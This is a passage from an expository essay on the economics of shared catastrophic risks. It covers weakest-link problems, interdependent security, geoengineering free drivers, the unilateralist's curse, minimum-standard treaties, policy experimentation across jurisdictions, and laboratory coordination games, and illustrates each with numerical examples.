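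Economists call this intermediate case a "weaker link" problem, in which effort above the lowest level still helps, but each further increase helps less. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, treats keeping out foreign pests as a problem of this kind.

Restraint by most jurisdictions lowers the total risk even if one refuses. If 49 jurisdictions halve their risk while the fiftieth stays at 5 per cent, the total falls from 9.5 to 7.3 per cent. This counts against Thierer's argument that restraint on AI is futile because some country will always refuse. But because the risks add up, jurisdictions also have a reason to free ride. One that relaxes its precautions saves their full cost and bears only a fiftieth of the added danger, whereas under a pure weakest-link rule it would lose all the safety those precautions provided.

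Theft comes much closer than accidents to the pure weakest-link case, because a thief who wants a dangerous pathogen will look for the worst-guarded laboratory. Better locks everywhere else only make that laboratory the obvious target. The same technology can therefore call for different policies against accidents and theft. A country with excellent safety procedures has done its share to prevent accidents, but it may have done almost nothing to keep the pathogen from thieves if another country stores it in an unlocked freezer.

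### Airline baggage and tipping

In some systems, one party's carelessness also gives the others less reason to take care. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, develop this idea using airlines that screen luggage for bombs. An airline checks the bags of passengers who start their trip with it, but not bags transferred from other airlines, so even perfect screening leaves it exposed. A Brookings policy paper, also titled *Interdependent Security*, adds the example of computer networks, where a virus that infects one machine can spread to the well-protected ones.

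Suppose a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. Without screening, there is a 10 per cent chance of a bomb in the luggage the airline checks in itself and a 20 per cent chance of one in bags from a partner, though real chances are far smaller. If the partner screens its luggage, the airline saves an expected 100 by screening its own. If the partner doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that the aircraft is lost anyway, so screening saves only 80. With ten unscreened partners, it would save about 11.

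If screening costs 90, each of the two airlines will screen if and only if the other does. Kunreuther and Heal find that, for a wide range of costs and risks, either all identical parties invest in protection or none do.

A small incentive can move such a group from the bad outcome to the good one. If somebody pays one airline slightly more than 10 to start screening, the other saves 100 by screening too, so it follows. The first airline then also saves 100 by screening and needs no further payment. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping in *Interdependent Security*, a later and more general paper with the same main title. They describe how to find the smallest group whose change of behaviour would lead the rest to change, and show that it is also the cheapest such group to persuade.

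For international dangers, this suggests that a handful of large countries might start a chain of improvements without a treaty covering everyone. But that works only where the value of one party's care depends heavily on how careful the others are. In the accident example, it depends on this very little. A jurisdiction whose 49 neighbours each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster has about 95 per cent as much reason to be careful as it would if they were perfectly safe. It is careless mainly because 98 per cent of the damage would fall on other people, which would still be true if its neighbours became more careful.

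### One party can decide for everyone

The dangers discussed so far come from too little effort, but danger can also come from too much of an activity that one party can afford alone. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls such a party a free driver. Unlike a free rider, who benefits from what others pay for, a free driver cheaply imposes its own choice on everyone else.

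Weitzman's example is geoengineering, by which he means spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 showed that this can work when it lowered average temperatures by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. One estimate puts the cost of offsetting this century's projected warming at around $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford. A government facing floods or failed harvests might go ahead even if much of the world feared damage to the ozone layer or changes in regional weather.

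In the model, each nation has a preferred amount of geoengineering, and the nation that wants the most, the "free driver", adds particles until it is satisfied. The others cannot easily remove them. The total is therefore the largest preferred amount, which resembles the best-shot rule, except that every nation but the free driver regards the last units as harmful. The model also resembles the weakest-link rule if we measure caution instead, because the least cautious nation sets the level for all.

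Weitzman assumes that a unit too much hurts a nation more than a unit too little. Suppose ten nations of equal size want 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 units, and each nation loses 0.75 for every unit above what it wants and 0.25 for every unit below. The free driver chooses 9 units, and the total loss is 33.75. Doing nothing would reduce the loss to 11.25, and the best amount, 2 units, would reduce it to 9.25.

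He proposes a vote that reaches this best amount without anyone calculating it. Raising the level takes three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it takes one-quarter. Eight of the ten nations would vote to go from 1 to 2, so that increase passes. Only seven would vote to go from 2 to 3, so that increase fails. The two nations that want less than 2 are too few to force a reduction. The required majority depends on how much worse an excess is than a shortfall.

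Geoengineering costs so little that nobody has to agree on how to share the bill, and Weitzman thinks this could make the problem easier to solve than free riding. His result depends on all nations weighing the two errors in the same way, and he calls his proposal naive, partly because countries have almost never agreed to be bound by an international vote.

In a real case from 2022, the American entrepreneur Luke Iseman, by his own account, released two balloons containing a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico without asking permission. That was far too little to affect the climate. He then founded a company, Make Sunsets, to sell "cooling credits" for further releases. Mexico's government announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company launched its next balloons from Nevada. The national ban moved the activity without stopping it, much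 as Thierer's innovation arbitrage would predict.

Weitzman's nations want different things, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the same trouble can arise even among parties that all want what is best for everyone, if they judge the facts differently. Suppose ten governments can each launch a project that would do harm, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently and act on their own judgement, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

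Giving every government a veto creates the opposite error of blocking good projects. If each of the ten has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, at least one will block it 65 per cent of the time. A majority vote does far better than either rule. If the governments judge independently, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is about 1 in 7,000. That chance is higher when they rely on the same advisers or the same flawed study.

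Bostrom and his co-authors say their result holds if each party acts on its own judgement alone. A blog post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, works out what parties would do if they also considered what the others' choices reveal. Suppose any one of ten governments could launch a project. One government's decision to launch matters only if the other nine hold back. If those nine act on their own opinions and hold back, they all think the project harmful, and their nine opinions should count for more than its own. So the government should hold back even if it likes the project. But if all ten reason this way, the others' inaction reveals nothing about their opinions, and each has grounds to trust its own judgement again.

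A government that favours the project can escape this circle by launching it only some of the time, as if by lottery. If good and bad projects are equally common, the post's formula implies that each of the ten governments should launch about 26 per cent of the projects it favours. A harmful project then goes ahead 23 per cent of the time instead of 65, but the ten miss a good one 7 per cent of the time. Real governments are unlikely to reason this carefully, and as the post says, they would do better to talk and then vote.

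Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history gives little support to their principle of deferring to the group. This is a strong objection to the principle where mistakes can be undone, since a dissenter's good idea may help everyone while a bad one does limited damage. The objection is weaker for irreversible harm, because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to judge how often dissenters would have caused one.

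### When a minimum rule works

Tiebout proposed a minimum rule for mosquito control. How well such a rule works depends partly on how jurisdictions' efforts combine to produce protection. A minimum rule is well suited to a weakest-link danger, where the lowest effort sets the level of protection for everyone, because raising that effort is the only way to increase protection. It is wasteful for a best-shot danger, where protection depends only on the highest effort. If ten countries were each required to build asteroid defences, they would pay for ten systems when one would be enough.

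Whether a minimum rule helps also depends on why the parties are doing too little. The ten identical jurisdictions facing a weakest-link danger only need to know that everyone will produce three units. A treaty that names the number may be enough, because each jurisdiction is better off complying as long as the others do. Varian makes a similar point about courts. In a weakest-link case, making a party pay for every failure does not in general produce the right amount of care. A standard of due care can, and it also gives the parties a single level to aim for among the many possible ones. Under such a standard, only those who fall short of it pay.

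Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, conclude that identical parties need no treaty. This result assumes that the parties reach the best available outcome on their own, an assumption that experiments have called into question. In any case, a treaty between identical parties would require no payments or punishments.

A jurisdiction that would lose by complying with a minimum rule is harder to persuade to sign. Suppose a poor jurisdiction values a unit of safety at 1 but has to pay 2 for it. Ten rich jurisdictions would each gain 1 from that unit after paying for their own precautions, but only if the poor one joins, because safety depends on the weakest link. The poor one would lose 1 by joining, so it refuses. If each rich jurisdiction pays it 0.1, the payments cover its loss and each rich jurisdiction still gains 0.9. Slightly larger payments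 would leave all eleven better off.

Caparrós and Finus prove a general version of this. A treaty that raises the level of safety has to include the party that would otherwise do least, and that party then does more than it wants. Without payments, it is better off outside, so no such treaty lasts. With payments, at least one can last. In their scheme, each member receives what it would have if it left, plus a share of whatever the members gain beyond that.

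As with paying a host to cancel its experiment, each rich jurisdiction would rather leave the bill to the others. But safety doesn't require all ten to pay. Two could cover the bill at 0.5 each and still come out ahead, so the likely problem is unfairness, with the keenest jurisdictions paying for the rest. The payment also has to come after the work is done, or the poor jurisdiction could take the money and produce nothing.

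Caparrós and Finus (2020) find that differences between countries can even make a treaty that includes everyone easier to keep together, for example when most parties want little safety and a few want a great deal. But the differences that make a treaty stable also tend to be those where cooperation brings small gains.

A treaty needs enforcement when its members can gain by breaking it. This was true of the pact among fifty jurisdictions to forgo dangerous experiments, since a jurisdiction that cheated secretly stood to gain 9. If a cheat expects inspectors to catch it half the time, the penalty must exceed 18 to deter it, and if it expects them to catch it one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 90. Barrett treats agreements not to do something, such as use nuclear weapons, as a separate class, which he calls mutual restraint. A country can keep such an agreement without spending anything,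 but it may give up a large advantage by doing so.

Countries have no common police force, so they have to penalise one another. As Anomaly reports, Barrett contrasts two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply once enough others had signed. Each new signature enlarged the market that outsiders stood to lose, and early signatories could trust that others would follow. The sanctions thus created a tipping effect, which good example alone does not produce. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only the 38 wealthiest countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without doing anything.

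Anomaly objects that the design of the treaties explains only part of the difference. The chemicals that damage ozone had fairly cheap substitutes, while clean energy cost much more than fossil fuel. This matters for dangerous technologies because trade sanctions may be enough to enforce an inexpensive precaution, but a government that expects great wealth or military power from an experiment may put up with them. Sanctions also require evidence, and outsiders can detect a banned chemical in the air more easily than a missing safety procedure in a laboratory.

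### What a single standard costs

A minimum rule can do harm if it requires more safety than it is worth. In the example of the poor jurisdiction, each extra unit of safety leaves that jurisdiction worse off by 1 on balance and each rich one better off by 1. With ten rich jurisdictions and one poor, the unit is worth having. With ten of each, the gains equal the losses. With fifteen poor and ten rich, the group as a whole is worse off by 5, and no system of payments can make everyone better off. A high standard that suits rich countries may therefore be a mistake for the world even when the danger is real and shared.

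The possibility of self-protection further weakens the case for a common standard, as Brooks shows with his divided island. In an example with invented numbers, a metre of dyke along one side of the island costs 1. A values the first metre of protection at about 10 and each further metre at 1 less, while B doesn't mind floods. If A builds a dyke around only the western half, the dyke covers the equivalent of three sides, its best height is 7 metres, and A gains 24.5. If A builds one around the whole island, the dyke covers four sides, its best height is 6 metres, and A gains only 18.

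If B cares somewhat about floods and values the first metre at about 5, a common dyke is better, with a total gain of 30.5 compared with 29 for separate dykes. Separate dykes require the equivalent of five sides, three for A and two for B, while a common dyke requires only four. As with the two towns' libraries, the savings from sharing can outweigh a difference in tastes. Uniform protection is also the only option when no inner dyke is possible, as with the collider on Long Island. If the strangelet theory had been right, no country could have shielded itself.

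To the extent that accident risk depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, there is another reason not to demand equal effort. Varian shows that the party that can provide safety at the lowest cost should then provide all of it. A uniform rule makes some parties spend heavily on risk reduction that others could achieve for much less.

This objection hardly affects a modest minimum. If a rule limits each of the fifty jurisdictions to a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident, the 49 that already meet it need not change, and the careless one must come down from 5 per cent. The total risk falls from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent, and only one jurisdiction bears the expense, which the others can help to pay. Getting the total much below 4.9 per cent would be harder, because all fifty would have to do more, and the cheapest way might be to ask a great deal of a few jurisdictions and little of the rest. The limit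 also has to apply to a jurisdiction's whole chance of an accident. If it applied to each laboratory separately, a country with fifty laboratories could meet it in every one and still have about a 5 per cent chance of an accident.

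## What separate experiments can teach, and when they are too dangerous to run

A limit of 0.1 per cent a year on the chance of an accident is useful only if somebody knows which precautions will meet it. For a new technology, nobody knows this at first. According to the laboratories argument, the way to find out is for different places to try different precautions and compare the results.

A government can try out a rule. For example, it might require permits for dangerous laboratories and see whether accidents become rarer. It can also let a firm try out a technology by imposing few rules or none. Brandeis was defending the trial of a rule. People already understood ice, so Oklahoma could learn only how a licensing law would affect the supply and price of ice. When a government admits an untested technology, it doesn't know what the technology will do, and the trial could cause as much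 harm as the technology is capable of causing.

Testing a new rule in one jurisdiction can also harm its neighbours. An opinion piece in National Review mentions the common belief that loose gun laws in one state affect the states around it. But a legislature can usually repeal a rule it regrets, while an organism that has escaped from a laboratory can't be recaptured by changing the law.

A government may find it hard to end a technology trial even when the physical damage is slight. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies wait to regulate a new risk because they need a great deal of information first. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and becomes politically entrenched before an agency can justify a rule. His examples include fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars.

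### Why governments let others go first

Economists who have modelled policy trials mostly conclude that separate governments run too few of them. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) began this line of work by modelling politicians who want to stay in office and whose rewards depend on how well their jurisdiction does compared with its neighbours. Suppose a governor has a 70 per cent chance of re-election under the existing policy. A new policy is equally likely to work, which would raise that chance to 90 per cent, or to fail, which would cut it to 30 per cent. The governor's average chance under the new policy is 60 per cent, so the governor keeps the existing one, even if the new one would benefit residents on average. If another state tries the new policy first and it works, the governor can copy it at little risk.

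Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, shows that governments may hold back from trying new policies even if they care only about their residents. In his basic model, two regions choose in each of two periods between an existing policy of known value and a new one of unknown value. The new policy's effects in the two regions are correlated, so each region can learn from the other's trial.

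Suppose the new policy is equally likely to bring a region a gain of 10 or a loss of 12 each term, while the existing policy is worth 0. A government that tries the new policy expects to lose 1 in the first term. It then keeps the policy only if it worked, which is worth 5 on average in the second term, so the trial is worth 4 in total. But if a very similar region next door runs the trial, the government can wait a term and copy the policy if it succeeds, which is worth 5 on average. Each government would rather the other went first, so both may wait. With ten such regions, a single trial would be worth 4 to the region that ran it and 45 in total to the other nine.

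A central government would count all of those gains, but Strumpf assumes that it must impose the same policy everywhere. He finds that it experiments more than separate regions do only if the policy's effects are similar enough from place to place, and that its advantage grows with the number of regions. The result can change if there are several new policies to try. A region then learns more by testing a policy that its neighbour isn't testing, so governments that want to learn from each other's trials can end up running different experiments.

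Like Oates, Strumpf does not consider a central government that treats regions differently, for instance by running pilot schemes. He defends this by arguing that regions may resist being given the least promising trial, that some constitutions protect their right to decide, and that central policies in industrialised countries are almost always uniform. He also describes a remedy that leaves the regions in charge. A region that keeps the old policy while its neighbour experiments would pay the neighbour a penalty.

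Other models of elections disagree about how much local politicians will experiment. Cai and Treisman (2009) find that centralization usually produces too much experimentation for society's good, and decentralization too little. In *Laboratories of Democracy*, local politicians introduce more varied policies than national politicians do. The model assumes that policymaking is hard to observe and that a great success helps a politician's career more than a failure of the same size hurts it. Decentralization produces more learning in that model only if districts are similar enough, whereas in Strumpf's model similarity makes waiting attractive. How much governments experiment therefore depends heavily on what politicians stand to gain, which the models alone cannot settle.

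In Strumpf's model, governments run too few trials because only information crosses borders. When damage also crosses borders, as in the example of the 50 jurisdictions, governments have a reason to run too many.

### Trials that neighbours cannot copy

In Strumpf's model, governments mainly decide whether to experiment. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) also let them choose which policy to try. Two districts want somewhat different policies. For example, one might prefer a more market-based health system than the other. Each picks a policy and then decides whether to pay to develop it. Both experiments have the same chance of success, and success in one district doesn't make success in the other more likely. After seeing the results, each district keeps its own policy or adopts its neighbour's, which suits it less well.

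In one of their numerical examples, developing a policy costs 0.25 and has a one-in-three chance of producing a gain of 1. A district on its own would develop it, because the expected gain of a third is more than the cost. But if its neighbour is developing the same policy, the district's own success matters only when the neighbour fails. The chance that the district succeeds and the neighbour fails is ⅓ × ⅔, or about 0.22, which is less than the cost, so the district would rather wait and copy.

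Each district can discourage the other from waiting by developing a policy the other would not want to copy. It therefore moves its policy past the point its own residents like best, further from its neighbour's tastes. Districts with similar tastes have to move furthest because they are most tempted to copy each other. Suppose the two districts' ideal policies are 0.3 apart, and a policy at distance d from a district's ideal lowers that district's payoff by d². The paper's formulas then give the following results.

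| Arrangement | Distance between the two policies tried | Average gain per district |
|---|---|---|
| What would be best for both | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each district decides for itself | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| A central authority will later impose one of the two policies on both | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Later harmonization helps because a district that doesn't experiment may have to adopt its neighbour's failed policy. That risk gives the district a stronger reason to run its own trial, so the neighbour doesn't have to distort its own policy as much to keep the district from waiting for its results. Callander and Harstad call this arrangement a policy tournament.

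The tournament helps only when trials fail more often than they succeed and the districts are not too different. In this example, separate decisions are better once tastes are more than about 0.35 apart. They are also better whenever the number of districts is at least one divided by the chance of success. If that chance is one in three, three districts are enough. With fifty districts, the tournament could help only if each trial had less than a 2 per cent chance of success. The model therefore gives little reason to harmonize the policies of many countries merely to encourage experiments. A payment from the copier to the innovator works better, and at the right size it leads separate districts to the best outcome for both.

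### Learning the wrong lessons

Livermore argues in *The Perils of Experimentation* that more information is not always an advantage. He distinguishes information about what a policy achieves, and whether that is worth achieving, from information about who supports the policy and how it affects political careers. When a town bans thin plastic bags, other towns can learn whether less waste reaches the landfill, but also whether council members who voted for the ban lost their seats. Bag manufacturers can learn which campaign messages worked.

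Accurate information about results can still lead to worse policy. Livermore imagines a caste society in which brutal policing of a subordinate group reduces property crime. Leaders elsewhere who ignore that group's suffering will see a success and copy it. He also suggests that strict voter ID laws may have spread across the United States because politicians had learned how they affect the racial make-up of the electorate.

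It is hard to predict who will benefit from a policy experiment. When towns banned smoking in bars and restaurants, most studies found little harm to local businesses, and politicians who supported the bans met no great backlash. Livermore thinks the tobacco industry ended up much worse off than if the federal government had settled the matter at the start. Yet an observer in the mid-1990s might have expected tobacco companies, with their money and organisation, to make the best use of whatever the towns learned.

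By the same free-rider argument, a government has little reason to avoid producing harmful lessons, since it bears little of the damage when others copy its bad ideas. For example, if a government dropped inspections of a dangerous technology because a firm threatened to leave, every firm in the industry would learn that the threat works, and governments would learn nothing about safety.

Separate trials are also hard to interpret, because governments choose their own rules. If a country with excellent laboratories adopts strict inspections and has no accidents, the inspections may not be the reason. Livermore cites the legal scholars Edward Rubin and Malcolm Feeley, who compared decentralized experiments to research in which the subjects choose their own treatment.

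### When a failure cannot be undone

In Strumpf's model, a government can always go back to the old policy. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a trial more valuable, because the government can keep a policy that turns out well and drop one that turns out badly. This advantage disappears if a failure is permanent. The table uses the earlier example of a policy that gains 10 or loses 12 a term, and changes only what happens when the policy fails. If it succeeds, only the host benefits in the first term, and everyone can copy it in the second.

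| If the trial fails, the loss… | Expected result for the host | Expected result for each jurisdiction that watches |
|---|---|---|
| stays at home and ends with the trial | +4 | +5 |
| stays at home and continues | −2 | +5 |
| reaches everyone and ends with the trial | +4 | −1 |
| reaches everyone and continues | −2 | −7 |

A host refuses the trial if it would suffer lasting damage, even though the nine jurisdictions watching would together gain 45. Those nine could pay the host to go ahead. If the damage spreads to the others but ends with the trial, the host runs it, and the nine together lose 9.

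In this example, when the damage both spreads and lasts, the host refuses to run the experiment because it would suffer as much as anyone. But a modestly larger benefit would change its decision. If success were worth 13 to the host instead of 10, and nothing else changed, the host would expect to gain 1 and would go ahead, while each of the others would expect to lose 7.

A failed trial is useful only to people who survive it and can still act on what they learn. A government that watches a neighbour's reactor fail can shut down its own. If the failure releases an organism that spreads by itself and nobody can remove, other governments will know which precaution was missing, but that knowledge will not protect them from the organism.

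Governments learn little from successful trials if the disaster they fear is rare. Suppose nobody knows whether a technology has a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. A jurisdiction that uses it for ten years has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if the higher figure is right, and about a 99 per cent chance if the lower one is. Ten years without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, but it might easily persuade other governments that the technology is safe.

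Fifty jurisdictions that all used the technology for ten years would learn much more. If the 1 per cent figure were right and their risks were independent, they would have a 99 per cent chance of at least one disaster. If the true figure were 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 40 per cent. Most of what they learned would come from whether a disaster had happened. Where even one disaster would be too many, the evidence has to come from smaller events, such as near misses, tests of separate components, and trials small enough that the worst outcome would be tolerable.

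### One rule or five

Uniform rules are also dangerous, because a mistake in a shared rule applies everywhere at once. Suppose every rule has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and five jurisdictions can either share one rule or each write their own.

| Arrangement | All five have a wrong rule | At least one has a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| One common rule | 20% | 20% |
| Five independent rules | 0.03% | 67% |
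| Five rules, with an even chance that all five copy one original | 10% | 44% |

On average, one jurisdiction in five has a wrong rule under every arrangement. What differs is whether the mistakes occur together.

Diversity protects well when one success is enough. Suppose five countries approve vaccines under different rules during an epidemic, and each set of rules has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong. Everyone benefits if at least one country approves a vaccine that works and shares it. The chance that all five sets of rules are wrong is about 1 in 3,000. A common rule is safer when one failure is enough to harm everyone, as when an organism that escapes from any of the five countries would spread to the rest. The chance of at least one mistake is then 20 per cent under a common rule, compared with 67 per cent under five different ones.

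Both comparisons assume that governments make mistakes independently, but often they do not. Strumpf recalls that ten other states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. Counting the eleven laws as eleven separate judgements would greatly overstate how much thought went into them. Governments that share advisers can also make the same mistakes. Correlated mistakes reduce the protection that diversity offers when one success is enough. They also make diversity less dangerous when one failure is enough to harm everyone, as the last row of the table shows.

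The difference between 67 and 20 per cent also exaggerates the benefit of uniformity for most accidents, because it is based on the assumption that every wrong rule causes one. A wrong rule might instead give a jurisdiction a 5 per cent chance of an accident, and a right rule none. At least one accident would then occur 4.9 per cent of the time with five independent rules and 4.5 per cent of the time with a common rule. If a wrong rule carries a 50 per cent chance of an accident, the figures are 41 and 19 per cent.

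When each risk is small, a common rule reduces the danger appreciably only if it is better than the rules it replaces. It may well be better, because each government bears so little of the harm its own rules can cause. But a common rule that is just as likely to be wrong adds almost no safety against ordinary accidents, and it removes the chance to compare the results of different rules.

### Room to experiment above a minimum

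Losing that comparison is a serious drawback. *Randomizing Law* argues that theory alone cannot resolve many policy questions, because theories give conflicting answers, and that policy varies little on many topics of national importance. If every country had to use the same laboratory filter, nobody could learn from experience that another design worked better.

A uniform rule can also be an experiment. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Behavioral Economics* (2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's mistake of distrusting a company that tries two versions of a product on randomly chosen users more than one that gives everyone a single untested version. Licensing an untested technology worldwide would likewise be an experiment on everyone. A rule that keeps the technology out until more is known is different because it leaves people with risks they already understand, although they may miss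 out on large benefits.

The usual reply is that a minimum rule leaves jurisdictions free to experiment above it. Livermore favours this arrangement for American water pollution, with national baseline standards and federal incentives for states to find better methods. The Clean Power Plan, a 2015 federal rule on power-station emissions that the Supreme Court put on hold, set a limit for each state but let states choose how to meet it. Livermore expected little useful information from letting states try different limits, and much more from letting them try different methods.

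That approach works best when inspectors can measure the result, as they can with carbon dioxide. They can't measure a small chance of catastrophe, so a minimum standard for such dangers will usually have to name particular precautions, which may lock in a poor method. The standard can reduce this problem by letting a jurisdiction substitute another precaution once independent reviewers agree that it is at least as safe.

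If jurisdictions may exceed a minimum safety standard but not go below it, their experiments can show whether more caution is worthwhile, but not whether the minimum is already too strict. If every laboratory must have two filters, some may try three, but none can test whether one would be enough. Evidence that the minimum is too strict has to come from exemptions for small, contained trials, or from research that does not put outsiders at risk.

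In Callander and Harstad's model, districts experiment first and accept a common policy afterwards. That order makes sense when the only loss from a failed trial is the trial itself. When a failure could harm everyone permanently, governments have to set the common minimum first, and can relax it as they learn from safer trials which precautions are unnecessary.

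## Laboratory games about shared dangers

Economists test theories like these by paying people to play games based on them. In a typical experiment, students sit at separate screens, choose how much to spend on a common effort, and take home what they earn. The experimenter sets the payoffs, so when a group does badly, it is fairly clear whether its members had the wrong incentives or failed to act on the right ones. This is harder to determine for governments because their costs and aims are partly hidden.

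### Why large groups chose the lowest number

Hirshleifer expected parties who share a weakest link to settle on the highest level of safety that suits them all. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the experiment that cast the most doubt on this expectation. In each of ten rounds, players in groups of 14 to 16 each picked a whole number from 1 to 7, with higher numbers standing for more effort. Each player earned $1.30 for the round if everyone picked 7, and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. A player who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 earned 10 cents.

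Once all the players pick the same number, none of them gains by being the only one to change. Going one higher costs a player 10 cents without raising the group's lowest number. Going one lower saves 10 cents but loses the player 20, because the lowest number falls too. This is true of every number, so a group can stay at 1 as easily as at 7, although players at 1 earn little more than half as much.

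In the large groups, choices fell, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the players were picking 1, the lowest number. Most pairs who played together reached 7.

Trust explains much of the difference. Suppose each of the others picks either 1 or 7. Picking 1 earns 70 cents for certain, while picking 7 earns $1.30 if nobody picks 1 and 10 cents if anybody does. Picking 7 therefore earns more on average only if the chance that nobody picks 1 is better than even. In a pair, the other player has to be more than 50 per cent likely to pick 7. In a group of fifteen, each of the other fourteen has to be more than 95 per cent likely to do so. Varian's result that the number of identical parties makes no difference under the weakest-link rule assumes that players have no doubt about what the others will pick.

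The players understood what was at stake and, as Crawford (1997) notes in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, were uncertain only about each other's choices. Traditional theory did not explain why groups ended up at one stable level instead of another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributed the outcome to players adapting to that uncertainty. Economists still disagree about whether such coordination failures are typical, in the laboratory or outside it.

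*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) reports more hopeful results from two-player games that compared all three aggregation rules. When the second player could see the first player's choice, behaviour closely followed the theory, with the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When neither player could see the other's choice, they got only part of the way to the best outcome.

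For a weakest-link danger, this suggests that a treaty has to do more than specify the right level of safety. In the number game, anyone could see that 7 was best for all, but the players lacked a reason to believe that all the others would pick it. A few governments can provide some of that reason by visibly acting first. This is easier to do with a law, which everyone can read, than with the daily practice of their laboratories.

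### Paying for protection that others can undo

In the number game, extra effort is wasted if somebody else does less, but an airline that screens baggage protects its partners whether or not they screen too. *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats* (Hess, Holt and Smith, 2007) turned this problem into a game in which players decide whether to invest in preventing attacks. As with the airlines, a group can settle on everyone investing or on nobody investing.

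When the players chose at the same time, they often failed to reach the good outcome. They did better when they could decide when to move, because an early investor showed the others that it was safe to follow. They also invested together more often when each player's own investment could prevent the largest single threat to that player.

That last finding is discouraging for large groups. If an accident in any one of fifty equally careful jurisdictions would endanger them all, each jurisdiction creates only a fiftieth of the risk it faces.

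Shafran's *Interdependent security experiments* also found that players rarely reached the outcome in which everyone pays to reduce the risk, even though it was the best available and would have lasted. They did slightly better in similar games that involved no risk.

Chance seems to make cooperation harder. *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues, 2009) compared an ordinary two-person prisoner's dilemma with repeated security games in which a careless player might suffer a loss. People cooperated much more when the payoffs were certain. In the security games, they reacted to whether they had just suffered a loss as well as to what the other player had done, and a government would make the same mistake if it judged its precautions by its recent luck.

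### A disaster line that nobody can locate

Some dangers have a threshold beyond which the damage becomes catastrophic. For example, enough debris could make an orbit unusable, and enough use of an antibiotic can make a disease resistant to it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how much it matters whether people know where the threshold is.

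They had 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, play one round in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and could buy ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip, whoever bought it, paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Each student also received a separate €20 so that nobody lost money overall. Before buying, the players proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

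With a known threshold of 150, free riding doesn't pay. If all ten players buy 15 chips each, each ends up with €32.50. A player who buys none while the other nine buy 15 each brings on the disaster and ends up with €22.75.

In another version, a spinning wheel set the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 after everyone had bought their chips. Within that range, each chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. The chip also returns 5 cents to each player. Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because no player will pay €1 for a benefit of 20 cents, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together.

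The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. The table gives group averages, with pledges added up over the ten members.

| What players did not know | Total proposed | Total pledged | Chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
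| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When players didn't know the threshold, they proposed and pledged more than players who did, but bought about half as much. Four of their twenty groups bought enough to have some chance of escape, at best 20 per cent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent of them bought at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far less than promised.

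Pledges therefore helped only where keeping them was already in each player's interest. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation. If governments that share a danger know what would prevent it, they may be able to cooperate without agreeing on how many people it would kill.

However, they may have to know this very precisely. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, predicted that cooperation would be possible only if the range of uncertainty was below a certain width. With the payoffs above, an extra chip within the range is worth its €1 price to the buyer only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) gives the results, with ten groups for each range.

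| Where the threshold could lie | Value of an extra chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

More than half the groups failed even in the narrowest range, where it was in each member's interest to buy enough chips if the others did too.

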